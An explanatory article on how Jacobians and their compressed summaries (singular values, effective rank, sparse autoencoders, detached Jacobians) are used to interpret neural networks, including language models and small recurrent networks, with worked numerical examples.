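# Jacobians and compressed summaries of neural network computation: what each shows and what each loses

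## What does a Jacobian tell you about a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Inspecting every weight does not explain why a particular input led to a particular output. Interpretability research looks for such explanations, and one of its tools is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

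A large language model's Jacobian is too big to read, and it differs from one input to the next. Researchers therefore work with smaller summaries: Jacobians averaged over many texts and translated into words, learned dictionaries of concepts, and diagrams of how those concepts affect one another on a single prompt. Each summary keeps only part of the computation. To judge what it leaves out, readers need some idea of what the full Jacobian contains and of the network it describes.

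### Inside a language model

Networks compute in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. The list of numbers at one layer is called an activation.

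A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that opens language models to non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, which a stack of layers revises step by step. This design is called the transformer, and the running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have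 added.

Each block contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. It never moves information from later tokens to earlier ones, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream.

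After the last block, a fixed unembedding matrix turns the residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Normalising the scores gives the probabilities for the next token. The model does this at every position, so it makes a prediction after each token of the prompt, not only after the last.

### The table, entry by entry

For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian J at a particular input is an m × n matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes when input j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. If the input shifts by a small vector δx, the output shifts by approximately J δx. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, stress that this description holds only near the input where one takes the derivatives.

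Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, gives a numerical example using a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of two neurons each. At the input 0.5, the derivatives of the four hidden neurons with respect to the input are about 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. Raising the input by 0.01 raises the first neuron by about 0.0074, lowers the second by about 0.0024 and barely changes the fourth. The Jacobian's entries describe how the neurons change, not their values, although in networks of a suitable form the Jacobian at an input can also be used to calculate the output there.

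Nobody has to differentiate a deep network in one go. The chain rule, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats as the cornerstone of all derivative computation, gives the Jacobian of a composition. If a function g follows a function f, the Jacobian of the whole at x is the Jacobian of g at f(x) multiplied by the Jacobian of f at x. For a stack of L layers this becomes

J = J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_1

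with the last layer on the left. The order matters, because matrix products change when one swaps the factors.

Moon writes a single layer's Jacobian as D·W, where W is the layer's weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. Only D changes with the input. ReLU has slope 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one, so the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is its weight matrix with the rows of the inactive neurons set to zero.

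Transformers add two complications. First, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the Jacobian of that step is the identity matrix plus the layer's own Jacobian. The identity matrix passes a change in the stream forward unchanged, and the layer's Jacobian adds the layer's response to that change. Second, attention moves information between tokens, so a small change at position t can affect the final layer at t and at every later position. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore write one Jacobian for each pair of positions, from the residual stream at an intermediate layer to the residual stream at the end. Combining this Jacobian with the unembedding step gives the effect of the small change on the score of every word the model might produce.

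### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

At most one hidden neuron is active at a time, and the output is the distance between the two inputs, y = |x₁ − x₂|. Training can produce this kind of construction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with three inputs and six hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each input. For each input, the trained network used one neuron for positive values and another for negative values, and added the two together.

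| | At input (3, 1) | At input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation (h₁, h₂) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Output y | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU slopes | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Jacobian of the hidden layer, row by row | (1, −1) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (−1, 1) |
| Jacobian of y with respect to (h₁, h₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Product: Jacobian of y with respect to (x₁, x₂) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

At (3, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises y by 0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers y by 0.1. At (1, 3), both effects have the opposite sign. The weights and the output are the same at both points, but the Jacobian differs because a different neuron is active.

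### Directions with gains

A Jacobian with two entries can be read directly, but for larger ones the next step is usually the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as a list of channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a gain, called the singular value. A small step along the input direction moves the output along the output direction by the step's length times the gain. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The matrix turns a ball of small input changes into an ellipsoid of output changes, whose half-axes have lengths proportional to the gains.

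In the small network at (3, 1), the input direction that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ equally has gain √2, about 1.41. The direction that raises both equally has gain zero, because it doesn't change their difference. When a few of a large matrix's gains are much larger than the others, the output changes a lot along a few input directions and barely at all along the rest, so the decomposition can replace a long table with a short list. However, a direction with a high gain may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

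### Features and superposition

The coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to recognise. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The coordinates are therefore arbitrary, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A feature is a direction that stands for one property or concept, and an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is approximately "queen".

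The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions, and it may not hold everywhere. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rely on a weaker version, that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions along these directions to work. They do not claim that the hypothesis covers every concept, layer or model.

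A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold many more than 1,000 features if their directions only need to be almost at right angles to each other. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out the small errors.

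The *Toy Models* experiments showed this by training a small network to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, in directions that overlapped. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say they do not know how much of this carries over from tiny networks with synthetic data to real ones. If it does carry over, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated things, and finding the features takes a separate method. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time.

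### Changing a state on purpose

Derivatives describe very small changes. Researchers also make large ones, by running a model and altering an activation on the way.

Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Ablation can understate how much a component matters, because some models have backup attention heads that become active when researchers disable the main one. In one set of published experiments, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost.

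Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Ostermann and colleagues describe a common way to obtain the vector, which is to subtract the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt (for instance, "Love" and "Hate"). For a small vector, the output changes by approximately the Jacobian times that vector. Since the Jacobian changes with the input, the same vector should have different effects in different contexts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that the effect of a fixed steering vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

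Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of finding where a model handles the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. One then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where patching changes the scores. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so this does not pick out components that deal with English grammar. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source would instead pick out components that deal with the language of the text.

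The result of a swap also depends on its direction. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron responds to the combination. Inserting the neuron's normal activation into a run on random words is sufficient to restore "Prize", but inserting the head's normal activation is not. Inserting activations from random words into the normal run instead shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary.

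### What a state contains and what depends on it

Three questions about a state are easy to confuse: what it contains, how the output depends on it at a particular input, and how the output depends on it in general.

Lincroft and colleagues give an example in which ranking the contents of an activation does not predict which of them the later layers use. They apply the unembedding matrix early, to the layer 20 activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Yet when they patch the same activation into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Later layers may also overwrite a token that ranks highest halfway through the network, or rely on information that never reaches the top of the list.

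Even in the two-input network, the Jacobian at one point doesn't capture the general rule for how the output depends on the state, which here is the pair of inputs. At (3, 1) the Jacobian is (1, −1), so the output rises with the first number and falls with the second. The general rule is that the output grows as the larger number rises or the smaller one falls, and neither (1, −1) nor (−1, 1) expresses it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that in a language model, the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with how that prompt uses the concept. Someone trying to explain one answer needs to know how the prompt uses the concept, but a method for reading activations across many texts has to isolate the general disposition.

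## Why is a full set of per-layer Jacobians hard to interpret?

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its Jacobians using standard network-training software, but interpreting them is much harder. The entries are unlabeled, too numerous to read, and different for every prompt. Few of them are likely to be zero, and multiplying the layers' Jacobians together combines many effects into each number.

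### The number of entries

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The Jacobian of one block at one token position has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. A change at one position can also affect every later position, so a text of 128 tokens has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs of positions in which the first can affect the second, counting each position's effect on itself. The Jacobians from a single starting layer to the end of the network have about 139 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, they would fill more than half a terabyte.

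Researchers who work with exact Jacobians first simplify the problem. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every block of three language models on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They passed the last token's activation through each block as if that token were the whole text. This gives one matrix per block and passage, but it omits every effect of one token on another. Even so, the Jacobians for Llama's 32 blocks contain about 537 billion entries over the 1,000 passages.

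### Entries without names

Each entry in a per-layer Jacobian relates two coordinates of the residual stream. Because those coordinates are arbitrary, an individual entry has no meaning of its own. Fernando and Guitchounts call the coordinates "bookkeeping channels" rather than neurons.

Rotating the stream by a matrix Q changes the Jacobian J to QJQᵀ. In general, every entry changes even though the model's behaviour does not. The gains from the singular value decomposition stay the same, and the singular vectors rotate with the stream, so they still pick out the same directions. This is a good reason to summarise a Jacobian by its gains and directions rather than its largest entries.

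### Few zeros

An MLP layer's Jacobian probably has few zeros among its 16.8 million entries, so ignoring them would not make the table manageable. Leaving out normalisation, the Jacobian is W_out · D · W_in, where W_in maps the stream to the neurons, D holds the neurons' slopes and W_out maps the neurons back to the stream. If the layer has 16,384 ReLU neurons and a tenth of them are active, each entry is a sum of about 1,600 terms, which would equal zero only by coincidence.

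A matrix can also have a very simple structure that is hard to see from its entries. A Jacobian with a single channel responds to only one input direction and produces output along only one direction, yet all 16.8 million of its entries are non-zero unless one of those directions has a zero component.

More meaningful coordinates alone do not make Jacobians easy to interpret. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, cite evidence that sparse autoencoder features match human concepts much more often than raw activation axes do. But when they placed ordinary sparse autoencoders on both sides of an MLP layer, the connections between the two sets of features were dense, and a naive table of these connections would have about a trillion entries for a batch of 1,000 tokens.

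### A new set for every prompt

In a ReLU network, nearby inputs can share a Jacobian, as all inputs with x₁ greater than x₂ do in the two-input network. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, whose slopes vary continuously with the input. The attention weights and normalisation factors also vary with the input.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives an example using detached Jacobians, which hold some of the nonlinear terms fixed. As Llama 3.2 3B wrote the opening tokens of "The 2019-2020 season", the matrix for the start-of-text token changed with each prediction. The token itself stayed the same, but its matrix changed because it depends on the whole sequence, and the rest of the sequence had changed.

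Jacobians from one prompt therefore describe the model's computation on that prompt. To describe the model more generally, a researcher has to compute them for many prompts and combine them. Fernando and Guitchounts average the 1,000 matrices for each block before computing eigenvalues, but the average need not have the same eigenvalues as any individual matrix.

### Many paths in one number

Each entry in the product of two blocks' Jacobians is a sum of 4,096 terms, one for each intermediate coordinate. Each term is the input's effect on that coordinate multiplied by the coordinate's effect on the output. For 32 blocks, each entry is a sum over 4,096³¹ routes through the intermediate coordinates, or about 10¹¹².

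There are fewer routes to count by block than by coordinate, but 32 blocks still give 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Each block's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the block's own contribution, so multiplying out all 32 gives one term for each choice of which blocks a change passes through and which it bypasses. These terms can cancel, so a zero entry in the product may mean that no route connects an input to an output, or that one route with strength 3 offsets another with strength −3.

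Reading each block separately avoids the sums but makes it hard to follow an effect through the network. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each block with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. The overlap was at or near chance level in all three models, so the directions one block amplifies most are little help in predicting which directions the next block will respond to most.

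### Ways to shrink a Jacobian

Most generic summaries reduce the matrix to a few numbers or a few directions.

| Summary | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (square root of the sum of squared entries) | Overall strength of the response | All directions |
| Column norm | Strength of the response to one input coordinate | Which outputs respond |
| Condition number (largest gain divided by smallest) | How unevenly the matrix stretches its inputs | All the gains in between |
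| Effective rank | Roughly how many channels carry most of the response | What those channels are, and most of the weak ones |
| Leading singular vectors | The strongest input and output directions | The remaining directions |
| Low-rank truncation | A usable approximation built from the strongest channels | The combined effect of the weaker channels |
| Eigenvalues | Growth, decay and rotation when the same map repeats | Temporary amplification when input and output directions differ |

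Low-rank truncation can shrink a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from about 16.8 million numbers to about 57,000 by keeping only its seven strongest channels. No other rank-seven matrix approximates the original with a smaller total squared error.

Fernando and Guitchounts calculate effective rank by squaring each gain, dividing by the sum of the squares to get a share pᵢ, and taking exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four equal gains give an effective rank of 4. Gains of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.18, although all four channels still transmit changes. An effective rank of seven therefore does not mean that the network transmits changes in only seven directions.

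Moon borrows two more measures from control engineering. Controllability is the squared sensitivity of a neuron to the input, and observability is the squared sensitivity of the output to the neuron. In Moon's four-neuron example, the first neuron's derivative of 0.740 gives it a controllability of about 0.55, the highest of the four. Its observability is zero because Moon counts only direct effects on the output, and this neuron affects the output only through the second hidden layer.

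Combining the two measures gives a list of Hankel singular values, which rank patterns of hidden activity by how easily the input excites them and how strongly they affect the output. For the feedforward networks that Moon considers, these values equal the non-zero gains of the input-to-output Jacobian. The method therefore adds information about which neurons take part, but no new gains. Moon tested it only on very small networks, where the dominant pattern moved to different neurons when some neurons saturated.

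### Spectra of trained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed these summaries for Llama at full scale. The condition number is about a million in the first five blocks, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle of the network, and rises to between 100,000 and a million in the later blocks. The overlap between a block's leading input and output directions rises from about 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end. An overlap of 1 would indicate a symmetric matrix.

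The late Jacobians look symmetric mostly because the identity matrix makes up a larger part of them. When the researchers subtracted it, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The apparent symmetry therefore doesn't show that the late blocks mainly stretch the stream along fixed directions.

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, and each pair describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. This is weak evidence of learned structure, because a random real matrix of the same size has about 99 per cent of its eigenvalues in such pairs.

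The result with the clearest implications for interpretability is that the product of all the blocks' Jacobians has a very low effective rank. It is 6.7 for Llama, whose last block alone has an effective rank of about 436, and 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with 42 blocks. Most of a small change at the first layer's input therefore either fades or ends up in a handful of directions.

Training appears to cause much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints from different stages of training, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining. This is a fall by a factor of about eight, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The method keeps at most 512 channels when it multiplies blocks together, so the value for the untrained network may be too low.

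The evidence doesn't fully support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many independent features can pass from the input to the output in one run. Effective rank gives little weight to weak channels, a few dimensions can hold many features in superposition, and the calculation leaves out attention to other tokens, which is how the last position gets information from the rest of the text.

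Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, included pairs of tokens. They subtracted the identity matrix from each block's Jacobian and tested whether the leading singular vectors of one block's Jacobian also fit another's. The vectors often fit in more than 30 trained language models, but untrained models showed no such coupling between blocks. Models with stronger coupling also scored higher on a public set of benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8, though this correlation does not show that coupling improves performance.

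This finding is compatible with the near-chance overlap between neighbouring blocks in the other study. Aubry and colleagues compared blocks' inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts compared one block's outputs with the next block's inputs. If two blocks both read from direction a and write to an unrelated direction b, they are strongly coupled by the first test and unaligned by the second. Coupling could shorten a description, since one set of directions might serve several blocks, but researchers would still have to work out what the directions mean.

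### Why a large gain may not mark a meaningful direction

A gain doesn't reflect how much activations usually vary along its input direction. If a direction has a gain of 10 but activations vary along it by only 0.01, the output varies by about 0.1. A direction with a gain of 1 and a typical variation of 2 has twenty times the effect.

Singular vectors also may not match the features a layer reads, because singular vectors must be at right angles to one another and features need not be. Suppose a layer reads two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, responds to both with equal strength, and writes the results to two separate outputs. The strongest singular direction lies halfway between the features, with a gain of about 1.22, and the second runs along the difference between them, with a gain of about 0.71.

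Depth can produce large differences in gain too. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) finds that the singular values of a product of random layers move apart as depth increases. Once the gap is wide enough, the product's leading output directions are close to those of the later layers alone, for a wide class of earlier layers. Such a direction may reflect the later layers more than the prompt.

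Small gains can matter as well. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed small singular values from the weight matrices of language models, and the models predicted text less well. Removing them after fine-tuning on a task reduced performance significantly. The study used fixed weight matrices rather than Jacobians, but its result is a reason not to assume that the weakest channels are noise.

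Some leading directions are readable. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden translated the leading singular vectors of detached Jacobians into vocabulary tokens. The output directions gave plausible next words such as "most", and the input directions gave "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt.

### The case for keeping the whole matrix

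The full Jacobian requires no extra training, dictionary of features or list of concepts chosen in advance, so it can reveal a dependence that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder captures only the features it learned in training, and a researcher has to decide how large to make it and how many features may be active at once. The Jacobian also applies to any differentiable network. Golden used the same basic procedure on six model families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and Fernando and Guitchounts used the same measurements to compare trained and untrained versions of a model.

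The best evidence that people can learn a mechanism from Jacobians comes from small recurrent neural networks. At every time step, a recurrent network applies the same function to its previous state and the latest input to produce a new state. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) looked for fixed points, which are states the network would stay in if nothing disturbed it.

One method defines a function q = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the speed and direction in which the state x moves. It starts from states that the network visits during normal use and adjusts each one to make q as small as possible. A state where q reaches zero is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there show whether small disturbances grow or die away. The method also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero.

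Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Brief pulses on three inputs set each bit to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones, and the last two had four unstable directions each. To check whether the saddles had a role in changing a memory, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased an input pulse. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it switched to the new memory.

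Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 different frequencies. In the Jacobians at the fixed points, the eigenvalues of the unstable directions closely matched the frequencies the network had learned to produce, even though its states moved far from those points. A direct check of the approximation also showed that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for every frequency.

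### From bits to sentences

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. For each type of network, it found about 500 approximate fixed points lying along a curve. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. The state's position along the curve acted as a running total of the evidence.

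A pattern whose eigenvalue has magnitude |λ| lasts about |1/log|λ|| tokens, which is roughly 1,000 tokens for a magnitude of 0.999 and 100 for 0.99. In the network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest pattern lasted about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few patterns could carry information from the beginning to the end. Replacing the network's update with its linear approximation caused only small errors.

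The Hartman-Grobman theorem gives this kind of approximation a theoretical basis. As *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains, the theorem guarantees that a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear version, provided that the point is hyperbolic, which excludes points where small disturbances in some direction neither grow nor shrink. Disturbances along a line of memory states do neither, so the sentiment networks come close to the excluded case. The paper says that this has not caused major problems in practice.

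Later studies extended the approach to more tasks. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) examined networks that sort requests into seven types and found saddle points in every one. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studied networks trained on up to 15 tasks. Tasks that required the network to remember an angle shared a ring of fixed points. Much larger networks trained without noise also shared such structures between tasks, so the sharing was not due to a shortage of units.

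Fixed points can also reveal similarities between networks that don't show in their weights. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks trained on the same task had very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A network's design may still matter. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* uses fixed points to compare networks with different activation functions and reports differences in their dynamics.

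### Why those networks were easier

A recurrent network applies the same function at every step. Near a fixed point, the effect of a disturbance after k steps is approximately given by the Jacobian raised to the power k, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues predict how the disturbance changes over time. A standard transformer has different weights in each block, so the eigenvalues of one block's Jacobian don't predict how later blocks will affect the disturbance.

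The inputs were also simple. The memory networks received no input between pulses, and Driscoll and colleagues kept the inputs constant within each stage of a task. The state could therefore settle, so the researchers needed Jacobians at only a limited number of points. A transformer runs a prompt through its blocks once, so it has no comparable resting state at which to take the derivatives.

Finally, the researchers could use the tasks to name the directions. Sussillo and Barak knew that their network had to store three bits, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare the curve of fixed points with the weights that produced the sentiment score. In the sentiment networks, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the state. Sussillo and Barak acknowledged that their tasks were "intentionally simple" and left open whether the method would work on problems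 that need more dimensions.

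## Can a Jacobian reproduce a model's whole computation on one input?

For some networks, multiplying the Jacobian at an input by that same input gives the network's exact output. Ordinary language models don't have this property, but they gain it if one treats certain parts of the computation as constants when taking derivatives. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output to within rounding error. It is less clear whether they also explain how the model computed that output.

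### Networks without biases

A bias is a constant that a layer adds after multiplying by its weight matrix. In a ReLU network with no biases, applying ReLU to a neuron's number is the same as multiplying it by the neuron's slope, 1 or 0. If the diagonal matrix D_k holds the slopes of layer k, the output is

f(x) = W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D_1 · W_1 · x

Everything to the left of x is the product that the chain rule gives for the Jacobian, so f(x) = J(x)x.

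The identity also follows from how such a network scales. Doubling the input doubles every value the network computes and switches no neuron on or off, so the output doubles too. More generally, f(ax) = a·f(x) for any positive a. Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives J(ax)x = f(x), and setting a to 1 gives J(x)x = f(x). The same derivation works for any other network with this scaling property, which is called homogeneity of order 1.

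The two-input network that computes |x₁ − x₂| has no biases. At (3, 1), its Jacobian is (1, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives the output, 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 2. The two products split the output into 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The Jacobian also predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input. It is the same wherever x₁ is greater than x₂, so it gives the correct output of 3 at (4, 1).

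### What biases add

Suppose the first hidden neuron had a bias of 0.5, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5). At (3, 1) the output would be 2.5. The Jacobian would still be (1, −1), and multiplying it by the input would still give 2. The missing 0.5 is the bias times the rate at which the output responds to it, which here is 1. For a ReLU network with biases b_i, the complete formula is

f(x) = J(x)x + Σ (∂f/∂b_i) b_i

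Around any input where no neuron is switching, the output of such a network forms a flat surface. The Jacobian gives the surface's slope, and the bias term gives its height. *Full-Jacobian Representation of Neural Networks* (Srinivas, 2019) calls the two together the "full-Jacobian". "Full" refers to the added bias term, not to keeping every entry of the matrix.

The published version, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* by Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), renamed the idea "full-gradients" and used it to criticise saliency maps, which score the importance of each part of an input, such as a pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no saliency map can have both completeness and weak dependence, two desirable properties. Completeness roughly means that the scores are enough to recover the output. Weak dependence means that the scores stay the same throughout a region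 where the network is linear.

The small network shows why the two conflict. If its bias were 5 instead of 0.5, its output at (3, 1) would be 7 instead of 2.5, but its Jacobian would be the same. Scores for x₁ and x₂ alone cannot reflect the difference. Full-gradients avoid this problem by scoring neurons as well as inputs.

### Image denoisers

Researchers first applied the identity to networks that remove noise from images. As Golden recounts, Mohan and colleagues (2019) built denoisers without biases, so that multiplying the Jacobian at a noisy image by that image gives the cleaned image. Each row of the Jacobian is a filter, a list of weights for adding up the noisy pixels to make one clean pixel. A row has one weight per noisy pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture.

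Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2023) applied the approach to the denoising networks inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They found that these networks act as filters that adapt to each image and use relatively few dimensions, and that people can interpret the filters' singular vectors.

Denoisers suit this analysis because their inputs and outputs are both images. Their input and output singular vectors closely resemble each other. A language model maps a prompt to a prediction of the next word, so its input and output directions differ, and interpreting them requires translating both into tokens. Language models also contain operations that break the scaling property.

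### Why the identity fails in a transformer

Normalisation is the clearest case where a layer's ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce its output. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the vector (1, 7), the average square is 25, so the layer divides by 5 and outputs (0.2, 1.4), leaving aside learned scale factors. The layer's ordinary Jacobian has rows (0.196, −0.028) and (−0.028, 0.004), and multiplying it by (1, 7) gives (0, 0). The derivatives are still correct. They give zero because scaling the input up or down scales the divisor by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged.

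Multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input causes the opposite error. If a network computes u × v with u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 6. The derivatives with respect to u and v are 3 and 2, so multiplying each by its input and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the actual output. Transformers contain many such products, including attention weights multiplied by value vectors.

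### Holding the nonlinear terms fixed

Golden's solution is to write each operation as A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input, and then hold A(x) at the value it took when the model ran. The Jacobian computed this way is called the detached Jacobian, after "detach", an instruction in standard machine-learning software that makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it takes derivatives. The model's output doesn't change, because the instruction affects only the derivatives.

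Elhage and colleagues had already used fixed attention weights to analyse small transformers without MLP layers or normalisation. Golden extended the approach to those components.

| Component | Operation | Held fixed | Still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x divided by its root mean square | The divisor | x |
| Swish activation | x · sigmoid(βx) | The sigmoid | x |
| GELU activation | ½x · (1 + tanh[…]) | The factor in brackets | ½x |
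| SwiGLU layer | Swish(Wx) · Zx, neuron by neuron | Swish(Wx) | Zx |
| Attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V | The softmax weights | V |

In the RMSNorm example, the detached Jacobian multiplies both entries by 0.2, which turns (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4) as required. Swish, GELU and SwiGLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU in the MLP layers. In each one, a gating factor controls how much of a signal gets through.

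An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and the softmax function converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to average the values. Each value is a matrix times the layer's input at that token, so the whole layer is linear if the weights are held constant.

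With every multiplier fixed, the rest of the model consists only of additions and matrix multiplications. A chain of these is a single linear map from all the token embeddings together (the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input) to the output vector. Dividing this map into blocks gives one matrix per token:

y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + J_k⁺x_k

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian, and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Each Jᵢ⁺ multiplies only xᵢ, although its entries depend on the whole prompt. There is no constant term if the model's linear layers have no biases, as in many open-weight language models.

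For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. An eight-token prompt needs one matrix per token, or about 75 million entries in total. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), a revised version of the earlier paper, reports that computing the matrices for a prompt of this length takes about 10 seconds on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Qwen 3 14B takes about 20 seconds at higher numerical precision. The matrices must be recomputed for every prompt and every new token, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained once.

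Longer texts require an approximate method that finds the strongest singular vectors without building the whole matrix. With Gemma 3 4B, this method computed the top 16 for each token in prompts of up to 100 tokens. Golden's longest test covered more than 400 tokens, but with only one singular vector per token.

### The reconstruction test

Golden tested the method on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He compared each number in the model's output vector with its reconstruction from the detached Jacobian. The relative error was about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. The revised paper reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. Because the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it almost certainly comes from rounding rather than a missing part of the computation.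 In the same test, the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output.

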